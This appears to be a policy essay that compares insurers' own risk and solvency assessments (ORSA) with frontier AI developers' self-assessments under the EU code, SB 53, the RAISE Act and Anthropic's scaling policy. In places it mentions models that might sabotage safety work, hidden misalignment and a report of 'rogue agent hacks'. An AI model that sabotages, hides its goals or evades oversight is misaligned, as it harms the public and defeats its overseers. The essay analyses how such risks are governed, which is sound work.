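| Non-adopters | 15 | 30 | 16.7 |

The adopters would look 29% less risky, and a regulator might conclude that everyone should adopt.

Eckles, Hoyt and Miller partly avoid this problem by looking at how firms change over time. They find that a firm's risk fell after it adopted enterprise risk management and that its profit per unit of risk rose. This is better evidence than a comparison of different firms. But an insurer may adopt enterprise risk management because it has just hired a more cautious chief executive, who would have reduced its risk anyway. Berry-Stölzle and Xu, in *Enterprise Risk Management and the Cost of Capital*, try to guard against such spurious correlations.

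Even an accurate estimate for firms that volunteered might not apply to firms that were compelled. *Enterprise Risk Management, Financial Reporting and Firm Operations* excludes financial firms from its sample partly for this reason, and gives the American ORSA law as its example. Insurers that had to be forced may put in less effort and benefit less, or they may benefit more because they had the most to learn. Only evidence from firms that had no choice can show which is true, and for insurers that evidence comes mainly from the two studies of misconduct and tax.

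### What people in the industry report

Before the American law, many insurers relied entirely on regulators or rating agencies to tell them how much capital to hold, according to Dave Ingram of the reinsurance broker Willis Re in PropertyCasualty360's *New Reg Initiative ORSA Turns Tables on Insurers* (2011). Pooser and Walker cite a 2015 survey by St. John's University and the consultancy Protiviti in which about 40% of insurers said they would begin risk assessments because of the ORSA. If that figure is accurate, the law led to a good deal of new activity. But the survey recorded what insurers intended, and a firm can begin risk assessments without its directors paying attention to them.

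Insurance Times' *Two-thirds of executives report absence of risk officers on boards, finds study* describes an older Protiviti survey of British insurers. In it, 77% of executives said their board "owned" the firm's Solvency II programme, but 27% said the board was only sometimes involved in running the ORSA, and only one in ten said the board used the output of the firm's capital model in decisions. Protiviti concluded that a box-ticking attitude was common. Pooser and Walker name Protiviti among the consultancies selling ORSA services, so it had something to gain from finding that insurers needed help. But the executives were admitting to a weakness in their own firms, which people are unlikely to invent in a survey.

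More recent answers are much more favourable. Milliman surveyed more than 100 people, including risk managers, actuaries, directors and some consultants, for its *2024 ORSA barometer survey for insurers in Ireland* (2024). Nearly 90% gave four or five out of five to the statement that boards and senior managers understood the ORSA's output well. Respondents had used the ORSA most often for decisions about dividends, growth and capital, and less often for investments or reinsurance. Milliman suggests that this pattern may only reflect which decisions Irish insurers had recently faced.

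Senior executives and independent directors agreed most strongly that boards understood the output, but they were in effect grading themselves. When Milliman asked what needed improving, the same group put the use of the ORSA in strategic decisions first. That answer is more believable because it doesn't flatter them. Actuaries and finance staff prioritized faster models, understandably, since they have to run them.

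Milliman didn't ask how insurers had used the ORSA in their decisions, but it gathered from respondents' comments that insurers generally use it to understand the risks of a strategy and that it is "not necessarily a driver of strategic change". That would satisfy the use test, but one would also expect it if the board chose a strategy first and then asked the risk department to check it. Some respondents complained that the growing list of regulatory requirements left less room for the firm's own view. Milliman is also paid to review ORSAs, and people who think the process is pointless were probably less likely to answer its survey.

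For *The ORSA Requirement*, Grima (2017) interviewed 48 European practitioners who helped prepare ORSAs. Their concerns included backward-looking reports, reports that omit material risks, and boards that rely on the ORSA too much or too little. Over-reliance is the less obvious danger. Directors who see the process run smoothly may conclude that the company is safe, much as Power feared.

Grima's paper is a useful guide to what can go wrong, but it can't show how often it does. He found his interviewees through personal contacts and their referrals, and he doesn't report how many of the 48 raised each concern. He also mixes findings from the interviews with material from earlier publications. His claim that most board members make decisions without reference to the ORSA relies on a work from 2011, about five years before Solvency II applied.

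Some American executives still seem unconvinced. A writer for Carrier Management (2026) describes conversations with insurers' chief executives, finance chiefs and risk chiefs that tend towards "strict compliance and a sense of begrudging reluctance". The executives felt overwhelmed by producing the report and overlooked the idea that it was their own. This is one person's impression, but it dates from 11 years after the first American filings, when any early confusion should have passed. Reluctance doesn't prove that the assessment has no effect, though, because executives can resent the work and still act on the results.

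### When an insurer fails

An insurer that gets into serious trouble despite having done an ORSA is a harder test of self-assessment than a survey. Eurovita, an Italian life insurer owned by the private equity firm Cinven, had about 350,000 customers. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which reduced the value of its bonds and offered savers better returns elsewhere. Early in 2023 the Italian supervisor, IVASS, placed the company in special administration and stopped customers from cashing in their policies. Five large insurers later took part in a rescue.

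The danger was that interest rates and withdrawals would rise together. Suppose a life insurer owes its savers 100 and holds bonds that will repay 100, but higher interest rates have cut their market price to 85. Ignoring interest, the insurer can pay everyone in full if they all wait for the bonds to mature. If customers withdraw 30, it has to sell bonds that would have repaid 35.3. The remaining bonds will repay 64.7, but it still owes 70. A test of higher interest rates alone would not have shown this loss.

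An ORSA is well suited to finding such a combination. But Eurovita's reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they included this scenario, or how the directors responded if they did. If the assessment missed the danger, the insurer needed better scenarios. If it showed the danger and the board ignored it, the insurer failed the use test. If the board understood the danger but couldn't raise the money, a better ORSA would have made little difference.

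The third possibility is plausible. Before IVASS took control of the company, it had pressed for more capital, but Cinven did not provide enough to restore solvency. The use test applies to the insurer but not to its shareholder, so a board can know how much capital the company lacks and still depend on an owner who may not want to supply it.

A single failure also can't show how often an ORSA prevents one. *Failures and near misses in insurance* (EIOPA, 2018) drew on about 180 cases since 1999 from EIOPA's database of European insurers that failed or nearly did. Poor management and technical provisions that were too low recur among the causes. An honest self-assessment might reveal both problems, which supports the reasoning behind the ORSA. But most of the cases date from before Solvency II applied. The database also leaves out insurers that noticed a problem early and fixed it, so any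 ORSA successes would be missing.

### A comparison that would isolate the duty

Confidentiality is the largest obstacle to better evidence. Hills and colleagues could see penalties and share prices but not the assessments themselves, so they can't tell which insurers took the work seriously. Their average increase of 6.4 points could come from a small change at every covered insurer. If only a third of the insurers had used their assessments and the rest hadn't changed, the same average would mean an increase of about 19 points among that third, and each theory would be right about a different group of insurers.

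Solvency II made self-assessment compulsory for almost every European insurer on the same day, leaving few exempt insurers for comparison. It also introduced a new capital requirement at the same time, so if European insurers have become safer since 2016, either change could be the reason.

The American exemption is more promising because a researcher could compare insurers just above and just below the $500 million threshold, before and after their states adopted the law. An insurer with $520 million in premiums probably differs little from one with $480 million, except that it must do an ORSA. The researcher would have to apply the separate $1 billion limit for groups, include mutual insurers, and check whether firms had held back their growth to stay exempt, for instance by looking for an unusual number of insurers just below the threshold.

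Insurers fail too rarely for such a study to use failures as its measure. Suppose there were 100 insurers on each side of the line and 0.5% of them failed each year. Over ten years, about five would fail on each side if the ORSA had no effect. If it halved the risk, about 2.5 of the insurers required to do one would fail, and a gap that small could easily arise by chance.

A better measure would be something that happens every year. American insurers report how their past estimates of claims turned out, so a researcher could test whether insurers subject to the ORSA are less likely to set aside too little. The researcher could also compare the share of capital they lost in a hurricane with the share lost by exempt insurers that had similar customers in the same counties. Both measures are closer to the law's purpose than share prices or tax. The researcher should also count penalties for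 mistreating customers, in case the insurers became safer partly by treating customers worse.

From January 2027, Europe will have its own threshold, a €100 million premium limit for small non-life insurers that want to do an ORSA every two years instead of every year. Researchers could compare firms above and below that limit to test whether annual assessments do more good than less frequent ones. They should include all firms below the limit, because if they looked only at those that chose the longer interval, they would again be studying volunteers. Small firms also receive other concessions under the new rules, so it would be harder to attribute any difference to the ORSA alone.

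Supervisors could get some evidence sooner from the ORSAs they already hold. They could have experienced reviewers grade the 2021 reports with insurers' names removed, then check whether insurers with higher grades lost less when interest rates rose in 2022. Well-run insurers would probably do better on both counts, so a link wouldn't show that compulsory self-assessment had reduced losses. But if the grades were unrelated to the losses, supervisors would have good reason to doubt that a well-written assessment is strong evidence of how an insurer manages its risks.

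## What the insurers' experience suggests for AI developers' self-assessments

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models also assess the risks of their own models. They examine, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or might sabotage the company's safety work. The argument for giving developers this task is much like the one for the ORSA. Developers know more about their models than any regulator, and the models change too quickly for detailed rules. Developers also have a reason similar to insurers' to reach a reassuring conclusion, since finding a serious danger may mean delaying a product while competitors release theirs.

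### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public. Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission says the chapter concerns only a small number of providers.

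A company that signs writes a framework for managing these risks (Commitment 1). For each model, it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable (Commitments 2 to 4). It then gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, its reasons for proceeding (Commitment 7). Under Measure 4.2, the company may develop, release or use the model only if it has determined that the risks meet its criteria for acceptable risk. This is stricter than the insurers' use test, because an insurer's board can consider a bad result under Article 45(4) and still go ahead. However, the company sets the criteria itself and judges whether the risks meet them.

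The California Legislature's *SB 53* has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which happens to match the premium threshold for the American ORSA. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires these developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that a developer must review its framework at least once a year. The developer must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day it releases the model.

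California's law also covers models that a company uses but hasn't released. The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers replaced that requirement with confidential summaries and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

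New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. New York and California require identical frameworks and reports, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, but New York's act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The office reports to the superintendent of financial services, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The superintendent also supervises New York's insurers, so the same official will be responsible for reviewing ORSAs and overseeing AI developers' assessments.

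### What the companies' own policies add

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, goes further than these laws in several ways. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months (section 3.1). In it, the company's experts describe how its models could cause a catastrophe, what tests have found, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. They also explain whether the benefits justify that risk (section 3.3). The public version leaves out some sensitive details, but at least 200 employees receive the full text (section 4), so many informed readers could notice a misleading passage.

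Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend, on eight claims, such as that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own AI. Insurance has no equivalent to this review. Claude may well find errors in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence that models like Claude can be trusted.

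Other developers have adopted similar frameworks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal advisory group reviewed the safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, and the company's leaders made the final decision. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 called for a reasoned case for safety before the company released any model that had reached a critical level of capability.

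### How these assessments compare with the ORSA

| Feature of the ORSA | Do AI developers have it? | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Own view of risk (Article 45(1)) | Yes | EU code, Measure 4.1; Anthropic's policy, section 3.3 |
| External benchmark (the SCR, Article 101) | No | Anthropic's policy, section 1, which contains its own recommendations |
| Named owner (the board, Article 40) | In part | EU code, Commitment 8; Anthropic's policy, sections 3.4 and 4 |
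| Use in decisions (Article 45(4)) | In part | EU code, Measure 4.2; SB 53, section 22757.12 |
| Triggers for reassessment (Article 45(5)) | Yes | EU code, Measure 7.6; Anthropic's policy, section 3.1 |
| Confidential filing (Article 45(6)) | In part | EU code, Commitment 7; SB 53, section 22757.12 |
| Expert supervisor | In part | AI Office in the EU; from 2027, New York's new office |

The missing benchmark is the most serious gap. An insurer that underestimates its own risk must still meet the SCR, but a developer has no such minimum. California's law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, but it sets no limit on how likely a model may be to cause one. The SCR specifies both an amount and a probability.

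AI companies have written their own thresholds, and they can change them. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that automates AI research. A model would cross it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold would also be crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automated research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version clarifies that the threshold isn't crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant.

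There are good reasons to refine a definition that Anthropic acknowledges has been hard to apply, but an insurer can't redefine its SCR in a year when its margin is thin. METR, an outside group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has already disagreed with Anthropic about where the company's models stood. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could reach that view because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and other unpublished data.

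Anthropic clearly names the owners of its assessment, but they are executives. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on a Risk Report and on any release that depends on it. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. This is closer to the American ORSA, where an executive signs and the board receives a copy, than to the European one. The board and the trust must approve a report only when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers would pose similar risks anyway.

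Anthropic's triggers for a new assessment are more specific than the insurers' "significant change". It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. Suppose staff began using such a model on 5 March and the company made that determination on 20 March. The analysis could appear as late as 19 April, after 45 days of use. The August report describes a separate review before internal use, so the model wouldn't necessarily go unchecked for those 45 days, but outsiders would learn about the risk only afterwards.

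AI developers publish more of their self-assessments than insurers do. ORSA reports are confidential, but anyone can read most of Anthropic's Risk Report. However, a company may write less candidly for the public and its competitors than for a supervisor. California's confidential summaries address this problem, but a summary is a poor substitute for the full assessment because its author chooses what to leave out.

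Anthropic has also agreed to obtain an outside review if its models have crossed the automated research threshold and its public report omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them (section 3.6). Separately, a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures (section 4). This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company that followed its procedures but judged its risks badly could still pass.

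To supervise developers, California chose an emergency management agency, which has little reason to employ specialists in AI models. New York's financial regulator has years of practice in reading companies' accounts of their own risks, but that experience won't equip it to judge whether a model could help to design a virus. Insurance supervisors can compare similar firms, but both agencies will find this hard because there are only a few frontier developers and each can define its thresholds differently.

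### A commitment that Anthropic removed

A company can commit in advance to stop if an assessment turns out badly, as Anthropic did in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

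Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise on 24 February 2026, reasoning that the overall danger depends on every developer. It said that if one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

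The policy still commits Anthropic to delay, but only for models beyond the automated research threshold, and only in two situations (Appendix A). In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither situation includes a close race with a careless competitor, where the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

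Its argument about competitors has some force, and it has no parallel in insurance. If the coastal insurer stops selling policies and a careless competitor takes the business, the customers don't become less safe. But every developer can use the same argument. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The combined chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If one of them stopped, it would fall only to 3.9%, so each could say that its own restraint would achieve little. All five could carry on for that reason, even though they would remove the risk completely if they all stopped.

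The timing also gives reason for suspicion. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached a research threshold requiring further safety work. This doesn't show that the difficulty caused the change, which the company must have been preparing for more than two weeks. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the new version broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. A commitment that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep resembles a risk tolerance limit that an insurer's board relaxes once the insurer reaches it.

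### Releases that companies delayed

Developers did hold models back in 2026, but it matters why they did so.

| Decision | Stated reason | Did an assessment prompt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its Mythos model for four months | Safety | Probably |
| OpenAI pauses training in the summer | A security breach | No, an incident did |
| Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks | Two incidents reported in July | No, incidents did |
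| Anthropic pauses the general release of new frontier models | A safeguard was not good enough | Yes |
| Anthropic delays training its latest model by at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety | Unclear |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Mythos delay in defending the company's record (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced his company to pause (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), and Anthropic made a similar decision (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). These two summer pauses show that companies can stop when something goes wrong. But an assessment is supposed to find problems before they cause an incident, just as an ORSA should show an insurer that it needs reinsurance before a storm hits.

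The pause in general releases is the best evidence that an assessment changed a decision. Amodei disclosed it on 30 November, writing that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had therefore delayed some launches, giving up revenue at least for a time. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

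Reports differ on what the six weeks refer to. Johnson describes a delay in release, while Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, writes that Anthropic was delaying the model's training by at least that long. Amodei told Ortutay's news agency that no specific incident prompted the training delay.

Outsiders know about the failed test mainly from Anthropic, and they can't easily tell how much the pause cost the company. Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have welcomed the caution, expected a short delay, or had other reasons to buy. The question that exposes box-ticking on an insurer's board would help here too. If Anthropic wrote down the required standard before it tested the classifiers, the result decided the matter, but if executives chose the standard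 afterwards, they could just as easily have chosen one that the classifiers met.

### What employees told Axios

Six days before that announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a debate inside the two companies. More than two dozen people familiar with it told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

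OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The unnamed sources chose to speak to a reporter, so they aren't a random sample of employees, and readers can't tell from the article how many of their colleagues agree. Even so, it provides evidence that supervisors of insurers rarely get, because executives approve official reports but didn't approve these accounts. Judging by Milliman's survey of Irish insurers, a supervisor of AI developers should expect more reassuring answers from a company's leaders than from its researchers. Under its policy, Anthropic gives staff ways to report breaches anonymously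 and promises to protect them from retaliation. A supervisor could also hold confidential interviews with the people who ran the tests.

Rules tied to release can also miss models that a company keeps internal. If a company decides that its best model is too dangerous to sell but uses it for research, it never has to file a report that is due on the day of release. California's summaries cover that case, and so does Measure 4.2 of the EU code, which applies to developing and using a model as well as to selling it.

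### Where the analogy fails

Unlike insurers, who have records of past losses, AI developers have no record of catastrophes. Even the coastal insurer's short, imperfect data include some storms. Suppose a developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe. If every release carried the same risk, this record would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to 14% per release. The developer would need about 600 releases without a catastrophe to rule out a risk above 0.5%. Even then, the calculation would be unreliable because each new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't.

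Developers therefore rely on tests, reasoning and verbal descriptions of risk. In its August report, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that any catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean 5% and 60%. If such misalignment would otherwise always lead to catastrophe, the remaining risk would be 5% × 40%, or 2%. Another reader might take them to mean 1% and 70%, which gives 0.3%. The two could agree with every sentence in the report, yet their estimates of the risk would differ almost sevenfold. Insurers also describe some risks in words, but usually only a few peripheral ones, such as the loss of a main broker.

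The other large difference is how much capital can help after a mistake. When the coastal insurer underestimates a storm, it can pay the extra claims from its own funds and the homeowners can rebuild, but a developer's money can't undo an epidemic. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November. Holding all of it in reserve would not make a dangerous model any safer, so developers can only reduce the risk or decide not to go ahead.

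Outsiders would also bear most of the harm. Anthropic's initial market value was $1.5 trillion. If a company of that value could earn $5 billion by releasing a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of harm, the expected harm would be $20 billion. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss would be at most $1.5 billion. The release would be worth at least $3.5 billion to them and still be a terrible decision for everyone else. If the catastrophe happened, shareholders would bear at most 7.5% of the harm. By contrast, if the coastal insurer lost €200 million, its shareholders would bear €180 million, or 90%.

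This weakens the reasoning behind the use test, which is that a firm relying on its own assessment loses money when the assessment is wrong. A developer has much less money to lose from underestimating a catastrophe. Its executives and employees have other reasons to take the risk seriously, since they would have to live through the disaster too, and many of them joined these companies because they worry about it. But regulators can't count on every future executive sharing that worry.

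Self-assessment may also make a company's conduct worse. In their study of misconduct by American insurers, Hills and colleagues concluded that some insurers treated customers worse after the ORSA because managers learned how little a violation would cost. A developer that assesses its legal exposure under California's law might likewise discover that the maximum penalty is $1 million. Assessments should therefore measure harm to the public separately from harm to the company, as Anthropic does under its policy by considering whether the benefits to the world justify the risks.

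### What developers and regulators could borrow

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett applied a risk governance model common in banks and insurers to AI developers. In this model, research and product teams manage the risks of their own work, a separate risk team advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check both. Schuett later argued that frontier developers particularly need internal auditors, who report to the board and so give directors information that hasn't come through management.

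Nobody has tested the following ideas on AI developers, and they are inferences from what happened at insurers and banks.

Developers could set their standards before they see test results. Suppose a company decides in March that it will delay a release if more than two in 1,000 dangerous requests get through its safeguards, and a test in May finds that five do. Executives could still release the model, but they would have to change a written limit and explain why. A faulty test could be a good reason. Without the written limit, nobody outside the discussion would know that the company had earlier considered five too many.

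Developers could also assess a model before they have spent most of the money on it. A developer that has just paid for a long training run has a strong reason to find the risk acceptable, like an insurer that runs its ORSA after approving its plan. The developer could assess the risk before training, based on the capabilities it expects the model to have, and again before employees use the model widely and before release. The first assessment would be the least accurate, but stopping would cost the least at that point.

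AI developers could check their old forecasts, much as the Central Bank of Ireland checked insurers' old projections, to get some of the data that catastrophes can't provide. A developer could record which difficult tasks it expects its next model to manage and how well it expects each safeguard to work, then publish how often it was right. If its models' abilities repeatedly surprised it, it would have less reason to trust its own claim that the next one was safe. But good forecasts of everyday abilities wouldn't prove that a developer could foresee a catastrophe.

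In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes American legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the pace of development. Ortutay reports that he would block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. If the developer's own assessment determined whether a model had reached such a level, the company would gain from a low estimate, much like the German banks whose estimates set their capital requirements. Article 45(7) is meant to prevent this for insurers. Legislators who applied the same rule to AI would base the legal limit on tests by outsiders and keep the developer's own assessment as a separate document, in which the developer could admit doubts more safely.

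Evaluators inside the companies could help with those tests. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic, according to Johnson. They can see more than a supervisor who reads a report, but the company invited them and could presumably ask them to leave, whereas an insurance examiner has a legal right to be at the insurer. Amodei wants the legislation to include embedded evaluators, which could give them a similar right.

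Regulators could also collect reports of near misses, which happen far more often than catastrophes. EIOPA's database of insurers that failed or nearly failed shows that such records can reveal common causes. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. But there are so few frontier developers that the office may have to remove a good deal of detail to keep them anonymous, and engineers at other companies would need that detail to avoid the same mistake.
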